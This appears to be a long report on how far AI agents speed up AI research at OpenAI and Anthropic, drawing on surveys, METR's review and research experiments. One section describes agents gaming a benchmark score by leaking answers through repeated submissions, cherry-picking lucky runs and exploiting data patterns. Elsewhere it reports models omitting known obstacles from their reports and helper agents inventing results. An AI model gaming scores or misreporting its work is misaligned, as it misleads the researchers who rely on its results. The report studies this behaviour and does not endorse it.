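| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, all tasks | 69% |
| Analysis, all tasks | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Making environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The 58% for analysis looks high for a stage of research that depends so much on judgement. Part of the reason may be how OpenAI makes such estimates. OpenAI explained in September that an AI agent reviews researchers' sessions and classifies the outcomes, and that the company counts only tasks whose real outcome it can establish. Checking whether a chart has the right numbers is easy, but it may take months to learn whether someone drew the right lesson from a surprising result, so cases like that probably drop out of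 the count.

OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 20% of awkward ones. If routine tasks make up a tenth of what researchers delegate in March and half in October, the average success rate rises from 25% to 45%, though the agents haven't improved at all. A move to harder tasks would instead hide some of the improvement, and in September OpenAI found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks than before. Comparing tasks of the same length removes only part of the problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

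The November rates leave out what agents achieve with some steering. In the months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. An agent that fails at 65% of long tasks can still save time if handing over the task and checking the result are quick, so these rates are compatible with a speed-up but don't measure it.

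### Agent hours and what researchers would trade for them

Between May and October 2026, the daily work done by the average OpenAI researcher's agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. In October the median researcher's agents used about $2,400 of computation a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran 16 or more. Before that, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported a 124-fold rise since December in agent output for the typical research employee. These figures measure inputs to research, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them.

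The number of experiments is a closer measure of research results. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

A restriction OpenAI imposed the same month suggests that chips were scarce. On 7 August the company limited work on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, because early evidence suggested the model might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers apparently had plenty of other uses ready for the chips. If that is normal, the supply of chips already limits how many experiments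 faster coding can add.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. These answers give a rough estimate of the speed-up. If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, then six people with agents produce about as much as ten without. The agents therefore multiply output by about 1.7 if output is proportional to team size, or 1.3 if it grows only with the square root of team size. The answer about computing power gives about 1.4, if output is proportional to computing power. But the trade was hypothetical, and people can value a tool more than its effect on their output justifies.

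Infobae (2026) reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is good evidence that the agents have become useful, but the researchers were comparing helpers and were not asked whether an agent could replace them.

### Anthropic's code share and automation index

According to Business Standard (2026), Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged (accepted into its systems) in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic noted that these figures probably overstate the gain, since more code isn't the same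 as better code.

The share is also weak evidence of who had the ideas. If a researcher spends a week working out a new training method and Claude then writes 500 lines of code for it, all 500 lines count as Claude's.

Anthropic came closer to answering the question with an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share was 26% in August 2026, and none of the tasks ran without supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the February share at under 1% and said its own models had made the ratings.

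The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated as quickly as the first quarter of tasks were. But researchers presumably started by giving Claude the tasks that suited it best, and the remaining ones include deciding what to work on.

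In its public risk report in August, Anthropic also estimated that the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the report, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible.

METR read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, later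 concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company also seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's own estimate is the nearest thing to an independent measurement because it comes from an outside investigation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's records of training and computing power, its internal surveys and the test scores of its unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They did not ask to use the unreleased models.

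Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which METR found rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

That ratio depends on several choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how far it falls when METR includes other companies' models.

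| What METR assumed or included | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the other assumptions about difficulty fit the data about as well as the one in the main analysis. The drop to 1.4 would make sense if Anthropic had been progressing unusually slowly before late 2025, which METR thinks is possible. Some of the later gain would then be a return to a normal pace.

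Readers can't check the rest of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts somewhat in its favour. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

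The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its researchers attribute about 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, though they call that a subjective estimate and think other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

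The staff's estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't mean a faster company. Both numbers can be roughly right, because if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast.

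### A single jump or a faster pace

In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the level of AI capability had risen but the rate of progress had not. One unusually good model can raise capability above the earlier trend. If later models then improve at the old rate, the company is ahead of where it would have been, but its progress isn't accelerating.

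The models that Anthropic has released are consistent with this reading. Even thezvi, who thinks AI research is speeding up dangerously, grants that they could show a jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. METR also had scores for three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. With those scores included, METR found a lasting change in the rate more plausible than a single jump.

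This weakens Naam's objection but doesn't refute it. The trend covers only three models over a few months, and their maker supplied the scores. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks have answers that are easy to verify.

AI progress in general may also have sped up for a reason unrelated to AI doing research: the arrival of reasoning models, which learn to work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023, and that the best explanation was separate trends for ordinary and reasoning models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Reasoning models explain less of the speedup METR found at Anthropic, because they arrived well before October 2025 and so already contributed to the earlier, slower period.

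OpenAI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is 17%, far less than a doubling, but the two indexes use different benchmarks and overlapping periods, so the comparison can't confirm or rule out a recent acceleration at OpenAI.

### Who had the ideas

For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers which ideas had mattered most in two of its models and where those ideas came from. The pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea they named. AI models had helped carry out those ideas.

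Some pretraining researchers worked out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 18 November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them credited Codex with key insights. Another said a person had the main idea, but it started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on post-training (the further training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant) and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, for both models.

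So agents have moved from carrying out ideas to contributing some, in one area of research. The evidence is thin, since it rests on a few people's memories of conversations, and they may remember their own part best. It also covers only ideas that worked. If Codex made 100 poor suggestions for every good one, its contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra would look the same in these accounts, but the researchers would have done nearly all the judging. Counting only successful ideas also understates the agents' contribution in some cases. If an agent quickly tested ten of a researcher's ideas and ruled them all out, the eleventh, which worked, would still count as entirely human.

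In the November survey, OpenAI's researchers rated agents below themselves at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, iXBT reports. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close review before it is used at scale. One pretraining researcher was sure of having better judgement than the agents for now, but was not at all confident that this would last.

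Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar distinction in March. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he says agents can finish experiments over a weekend that used to take him a week to code, but he would not yet let them "take the reins and design the whole thing". McCandlish similarly describes METR as concluding that AI at Anthropic can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's staff did tell METR about early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training.

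Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve divides the work differently. It comes up with new algorithms, including some for designing neural networks and chips, while people define the problems and decide how to score the answers. Matej Balog, who worked on it, says that people often learn from what it discovers. AlphaEvolve can supply ideas without good judgement of its own because the score shows which ones are good. Pretraining researchers lack a reliable score that takes little compute when they choose what to put into a large training run.

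The effect of Codex's ideas might show up in the quality of OpenAI's pretraining. In November Pachocki published figures for how well the company's pretrained models predict text they haven't seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. However, the improvement began with GPT-5.3, before GPT-6 Astra, and researchers had credited people with all of Astra's core ideas. Agents may have helped by writing code and running tests, but their ideas are unlikely to have started the improvement. The measurements are also uncertain. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of unseen text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way the company measured it.

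### How much faster

Agents that are worse than researchers at judging ideas have very probably made AI research faster at Anthropic. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. METR also thought overall factors of 1.3 and 3 were possible, and the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at about 1.2 and 2.6. At OpenAI, the trades in a staff survey suggest a factor between 1.3 and 1.7, but those are opinions about a hypothetical choice, and the company's index doesn't show a clear acceleration. A factor between 1.2 and 2 seems most reasonable given the evidence from both companies. This estimate applies to tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended work may be slower.

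One of the researchers METR interviewed explained how agents that lack good judgement can still help. People used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to code. With AI writing the code, they try far more ideas. The researcher still decides which ideas to try and what the results mean, but can be wrong more often because each attempt takes less time.

AI should speed up research less as researchers run out of chips for their experiments or time to judge the results. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

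## At which research tasks do agents beat human researchers, and at which do they fail?

A figure such as the doubled pace at Anthropic averages over work that agents do very well and work they can't do at all. Experiments on single research problems can show which is which, because the experimenters know how much help the agents had and can compare the results with human work.

### A research problem with a score

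Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher is the clearest case of agents beating people at research. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The strong model, which was quite small, had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The agents tried to raise the "performance gap recovered", a score that equals 1 when the strong model does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

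Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. In total, the agents worked for about 800 hours and cost roughly $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Before the agents started, people chose the problem and the data, wrote code for training and running models, and supplied working versions of the earlier methods. They also built a server that scored the agents' predictions without showing them the right answers, and a forum where the agents could share findings.

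Each agent also got its own starting direction, which the researchers kept vague. When nine agents started without directions, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They improved more slowly and ended with a lower score than agents with directions. A short list of directions was enough to make them try different approaches. More detailed guidance made the agents do worse, because a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing led them to rush into full experiments before checking the assumption that an idea depended on. Agents without a fixed sequence checked that assumption first with a small test.

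The agents came up with the methods themselves, often in directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which scored 0.75, threw out half the training examples. It mostly kept those where the weak teacher's label fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples, since a label that differs from those of all similar examples is probably wrong. Wen and colleagues found this idea alien, but they could follow it. Understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the solutions would have.

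The human score is a weak baseline. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, while the agents had 800. The humans also tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The experiment shows that agents can beat a week of competent tuning, but nobody knows what score two experts would have reached in 800 hours with the same scoring server. The agents could have beaten the human score without having better ideas than an expert, because each training run took less than two hours and they had time for hundreds of them.

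### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- Patterns in the data: in a set of maths problems, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so an agent could label answers without the weak teacher. In a set of coding problems, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models were usually right.
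- Lucky runs: an agent trained the same model many times from different random starting points, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 runs will be about 2.5 points above the method's average.
- Leaked answers: an agent flipped a single prediction, submitted the set again and learned from the change in score which answer was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of.
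- Running the code: on the coding problems, agents wrote tests and ran the solutions to see which ones worked.

The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Running the code counted as cheating, though a good engineer would do it to find out whether a program works, because the researchers wanted to learn how to train a model when no such check exists. The score did not reflect that purpose, so the agents could score well in a way that was useless to the researchers.

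Because of these loopholes, Wen and colleagues let the agents optimize only on the chat data, which was the hardest to game, then tested the methods on maths and coding. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method worked on both. Another worked on maths but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse for coding.

The researchers then tried one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't draw out Sonnet's own judgements well, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they started with. The agents were scored on two small models and one set of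 data, but people cared about larger models on other data.

Wen and colleagues use the result to question whether AI researchers need research taste. They suggest that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, trying a wide variety of directions might work instead. They point out that an elegant idea for estimating which labels are right can do worse than a very simple method. Their conclusion is reasonable for experiments that take under two hours, but not for large training runs.

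### Other work with a number to improve

Anthropic also asks its models to speed up code that trains a small language model. The speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. This compares the finished code with the starting code, so it doesn't mean that the model is 52 times as good as an engineer.

In another Anthropic study, from August 2026, agents mitigated ten alignment failures, which are cases where a model behaves against its developer's intentions. The team doesn't describe the study as a direct comparison with human researchers, so it is evidence that agents can do this work, but not that they do it better.

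Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list more successes on fixed measures. Agents have trained models about as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, faster than human experts had. They have also improved an automated research system's tools and instructions by keeping the changes that scored better on separate tests.

OpenAI's tests of whether a model can improve AI systems are of the same type. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Astra is the first model above that threshold that the company has released.

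In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets these thresholds, defined High as an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI asked nearly the same question in its poll comparing its newest internal model with a mid-career engineer. A model can meet this definition without being able to do a researcher's job, because the researcher still directs it.

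The company used five tests, which thezvi describes.

| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research debugging | Read the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment | Naming the cause of the failure |
| KernelGen | Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip | Same output as a reference program, in less time |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model from scratch | Reaching a set accuracy in less time |
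| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model within a fixed budget | A higher score on a stated task |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model from the data of a machine learning competition | Accurate predictions on unseen examples, ranked against reference solutions |

The NanoGPT result was a huge jump, according to thezvi, who sees it as a sign of how quickly AI goes from little help to great help at a task. But thezvi doubts that the five tests alone give a good picture, and wishes OpenAI were more curious about the scores that fell. Astra and Sol scored very close together on OpenAI's index of general capability, although other tests showed substantial differences between them. A general index may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model can help with research.

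The debugging test comes closest to measuring the judgement that researchers use in the Analyze stage. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, Astra's predecessor, failed some of these tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This matters to anyone who delegates research, because obstacles the agent omits take longer to find.

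Even when a task has a score, agents may need a person to keep them going. On PostTrainBench, a test of improving small models, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time ran out, according to a leaderboard note that Kirgis and colleagues mention.

### Why acceptance by a conference proves little

Most research questions have no score, so some developers have submitted papers by AI systems to conferences for reviewers to judge. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop at a leading machine learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of a language research conference, with people helping to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

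Kirgis and colleagues consider acceptances of AI-written papers weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. AI systems can also write papers at little cost. If a mediocre paper has a 15% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has about an 80% chance that at least one gets in, and need not report the rejections.

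### Six days on two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so an agent couldn't find the answers online. Each paper's authors wrote down a central question from it without hinting at promising approaches. The agent then tried to answer the question and write its own paper. The authors, who had spent months on the same question, reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

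One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

For each question, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for chips, a computer and web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that lets a model use tools and hand work to other agents. It could get reviews from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside reviewing tools. People stepped in three times: to repair a fault in OpenClaw, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a rewrite because the papers were hard to read.

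The reviewers rejected both papers, and both were confident in their verdicts.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Table-data paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to the ones they had started with themselves, so the problem lay elsewhere. The literature reviews also impressed them, and each paper contained a minor finding of interest. For example, training a model only on a harmful style of reply did not make it behave badly more broadly.

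The agents could handle the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented chips that kept crashing, collected reviews by email and wrote code to reproduce every result. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop they couldn't escape, which didn't happen. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%.

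### Early commitment, weak backtracking and caveats

The agents gave up good ideas after flawed tests. The agent working on tabular data considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It used small or artificial data sets, so a failed test was weak evidence against the idea.

If a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75% and an agent tests the old and new methods on separate samples of 100 examples, the new method will look no better more than a fifth of the time. With samples of 2,000, that would almost never happen. An agent that tries its most ambitious idea first and drops each idea after a small test is likely to end up with its least ambitious one.

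The agent working on personas committed too early for a different reason. It had planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods, but when the first gave some positive results, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The instructions set aside 48 hours for exploration before any writing, but another agent could waive this rule by judging that there had been enough. A later test of a rival method overturned the paper's main claim.

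When their approaches failed, both agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither started over with a new approach. They could have handed the question to a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. The agent working on table data concluded from its failures that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, and wrote a paper saying so. The failure of a few signals doesn't show that no signal would work, and Viet Nguyen, who helped set the question, called the agent's conclusion "a huge leap".

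The agents did not change course in response to the AI reviews, although they ran at least fifteen rounds of self-review without an acceptance, and those rounds raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The reviews listed serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, adding caveats and narrowing their claims until they could call the paper honest. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside tool's recommendation to accept some early drafts.

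The agents also used their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model credits, and the one working on table data declared itself finished 3.5 hours before the original deadline. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents learn from human writing what a few hours of work can achieve, and don't take into account that they can rewrite a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The agents also lost track of their instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

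Unlike the agents in the weak-to-strong project, these agents did not try to fool anyone about their results. They dropped their initial claims, which would have made more attractive papers, when the evidence did not support them. In five cases, a helper agent misreported or invented a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup after two trial runs. Although it had the full logs of what had gone wrong, it rewrote rules throughout the system based on a single run, and none of its changes seemed to fix the main problems. This task was itself AI research, and Fable 5 generalized from too small a sample, as the other agents had.

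### How far the two rejections can be trusted

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. But they complained about hand-picked data and conclusions that didn't follow, which other experts could check. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and most of the agents' records for that purpose.

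The rejections show that an expert who delegated a whole project to the agents would have got little back, but not that the agents were worse than a typical researcher would have been. No person attempted the same question in six days on the same budget, and many people with a doctorate would also fail to produce a good conference paper in under a week. The original researchers took months and used far more computing power. The agents also had to submit a paper and weren't allowed to report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed one of them towards its unsupported negative claim.

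The OpenClaw fault could have contributed, since each crash lost some of the agent's working memory. There were 14 crashes in one run and five in the other, yet the two papers failed in much the same ways. As a further check, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about table data to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding program, Codex. This agent found real data to test on, an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small trials, and again ended with a negative result and nothing new.

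These models are no longer the strongest. Kirgis and colleagues could not test what was then Anthropic's best model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. Trial runs with less reasoning effort had produced much worse literature reviews and writing, so some of the weaknesses do shrink as models improve. But the failures of judgement appeared at both levels of effort.

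In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two members of the team say they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They would like people who disagree with them to help run future tests. Their co-authors already disagree about why the agents failed. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents held on to a belief for too long. The second problem might go away sooner, because a better procedure for starting over might be enough to fix it. If the agents are short of new ideas, the next models will need abilities that these ones lack.

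### Predicting which ideas will work

The shadow evaluations test a whole project at once, so they can't isolate research taste. A narrower test is to ask a model and a researcher which of several ideas will succeed, and compare their answers with what happened. Chan and colleagues cite *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models in some situations predict better than experts which ideas will succeed. They also cite Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) as evidence that models are sometimes better than researchers at judging which next steps are worth taking.

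The qualification "in some situations" matters because choosing among ideas that someone else has written down is easier than running a project. The agents in the shadow evaluations had good ideas on their list at the start, but failed later, when they had to decide how much a disappointing result should count against an idea.

Still, even a modest ability to predict outcomes would be valuable. Suppose 5 of 100 ideas are good. A judge that approves 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones will pass 3 good ideas and 19 bad ones. If a company tests only those 22, nearly 14% of its experiments will succeed, compared with 5% if it picks ideas at random. Most of the ideas the judge approves are bad, but the company gets almost three times as many successes from the same amount of compute.

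An AI reviewer might serve as such a judge. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable one could drive quick progress, because a company could train agents to write papers that pass the AI's review. But both papers deserved rejection, so the researchers can't tell whether their AI reviewers recognized bad research or would have rejected any paper. The AI reviewers were also too lenient, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.

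### Scores the agents had to invent

Agents did best where they could see quickly whether an attempt had worked. This was true even within the failed projects, where an agent dealing with a crashed chip could tell whether it ran again. The weak-to-strong agents got a score after every submission, so they could tell that a method scoring 0.75 was better than one scoring 0.68. The agents in the shadow evaluations also got verdicts, but the table-data paper was rated a weak reject draft after draft, so the agent couldn't tell which changes were bringing the paper closer to acceptance.

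A check helps an agent only if the agent sees the result. A program can count a paper's pages in a second, yet both agents broke the page limit. In OpenAI's debugging test, the examiners can tell whether the model has found the right cause, but the model has to work it out from the logs without being told whether it is getting closer.

In the weak-to-strong project, people had turned a vague aim into something measurable. They chose the measure, hid the answers, removed patterns that gave the answers away and decided which data were hardest to game. Wen and colleagues expect this work to become the main bottleneck in their field as agents take over proposing and running experiments. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to do this work themselves. To find out whether a detector worked, they had to decide which data would be a fair test and how many examples were enough. They chose poor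 tests and trusted the results, which led to most of the reviewers' objections.

How much this slows AI research depends on how much of that research has a usable score. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress in easily measured work, such as making AI systems more efficient, but they don't think it will lead to explosive progress overall. In the simplest models of self-sustaining acceleration, however, efficiency gains are enough to sustain it. Kirgis and colleagues concede they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended, or whether the skills they tested are essential to faster progress.

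## Which domains advance on data and tests alone, and which need understanding?

Agents did much better on research problems that came with a score than on problems where they had to invent one. Whole fields differ in a similar way. In some of them a system can become very good through data-driven progress, which means more examples, more trials and a score, without a theory of why any of it works. Four conditions make this easier:

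- A cheap and accurate checker: a person or program can tell quickly, and almost always correctly, whether an attempt succeeded.
- Records of the work itself: the examples show what people did, not only what they later said about it. The moves of 160,000 Go games are records of play, while a champion's memoir only describes it.
- Cheap repeated trials: a system can fail thousands of times without much cost or harm.
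- Rules that stay the same: whatever worked last year still works, so old examples remain a good guide.

Where these conditions fail, someone has to choose without a score. That takes understanding, which here means the ability to predict what will happen in untested cases and explain why.

A field can be strong on one condition and weak on another. The checker in Go is so good that AlphaGo Zero needed no records of human games. Translation programs learned mostly from millions of sentences that people had already translated, although no program can reliably tell whether a translation is good.

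| Domain | Cheap, accurate checker | Records of the work itself | Cheap repeated trials | Stable rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games such as Go | Yes | Yes, and self-play makes more | Yes | Yes |
| Coding | Partly: tests miss some faults | Yes: public code and its history of changes | Yes, for small programs | Mostly |
| Mathematics with formal proof | Yes, once the statement is right | Partly: finished proofs, few failed attempts | Yes | Yes |
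| Protein structure | Yes, for proteins that laboratories have solved | Yes: about 170,000 structures by 2020 | Yes on a computer, no in a laboratory | Yes |
| Running a company | No: results come late and depend on luck | Partly, and mostly private | No | No |
| Theory of how to align AI | No | Partly: arguments, but few settled answers | No | Partly: the systems keep changing |

These ratings are rough, and tasks within one domain differ a lot. Programmers can check a fix to a sorting function perfectly, but they have almost no way to check the design of a system that other people will maintain for ten years.

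### AlphaFold and the solved proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can work out the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, but this can take months or years. Since 1971 they have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

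DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from that archive. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program uses a protein's sequence along with similar sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one often requires a change in the other. The network learned to predict shapes from such clues by comparing its predictions with known structures. It then predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences whose shapes nobody had measured, and trained on the parts it had predicted with high confidence.

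In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers regarded a score of around 90 as comparable to experimental results.

The program did this without a theory of folding. It predicts the finished shape, but its predictions show little about how the chain folds. Its builders did know something about the subject, since John Jumper, who led the work, had trained in theoretical chemistry. They also built some geometry into the network, such as the fact that the distances between any three points must form a triangle. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, dropped much of this geometry and was more accurate in many cases.

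AlphaFold 2 did noticeably worse on proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, where there was little data and a theory of folding would have been more useful.

DeepMind could easily check its program's predictions only because laboratories had already determined many protein structures by experiment. If each training example had required a new crystal, it would have taken months to produce. Half a century of work by people who understood protein structure made it a good field for data-driven progress.

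### AlphaEvolve and the design of chips

AlphaEvolve has no archive of answers to learn from, so it relies on scoring its own attempts. A person first writes a scoring program and an initial, usually mediocre, solution in code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A language model reads some of the best solutions so far and proposes changes. The scoring program runs each new version, and good ones go into a database that supplies examples for later proposals.

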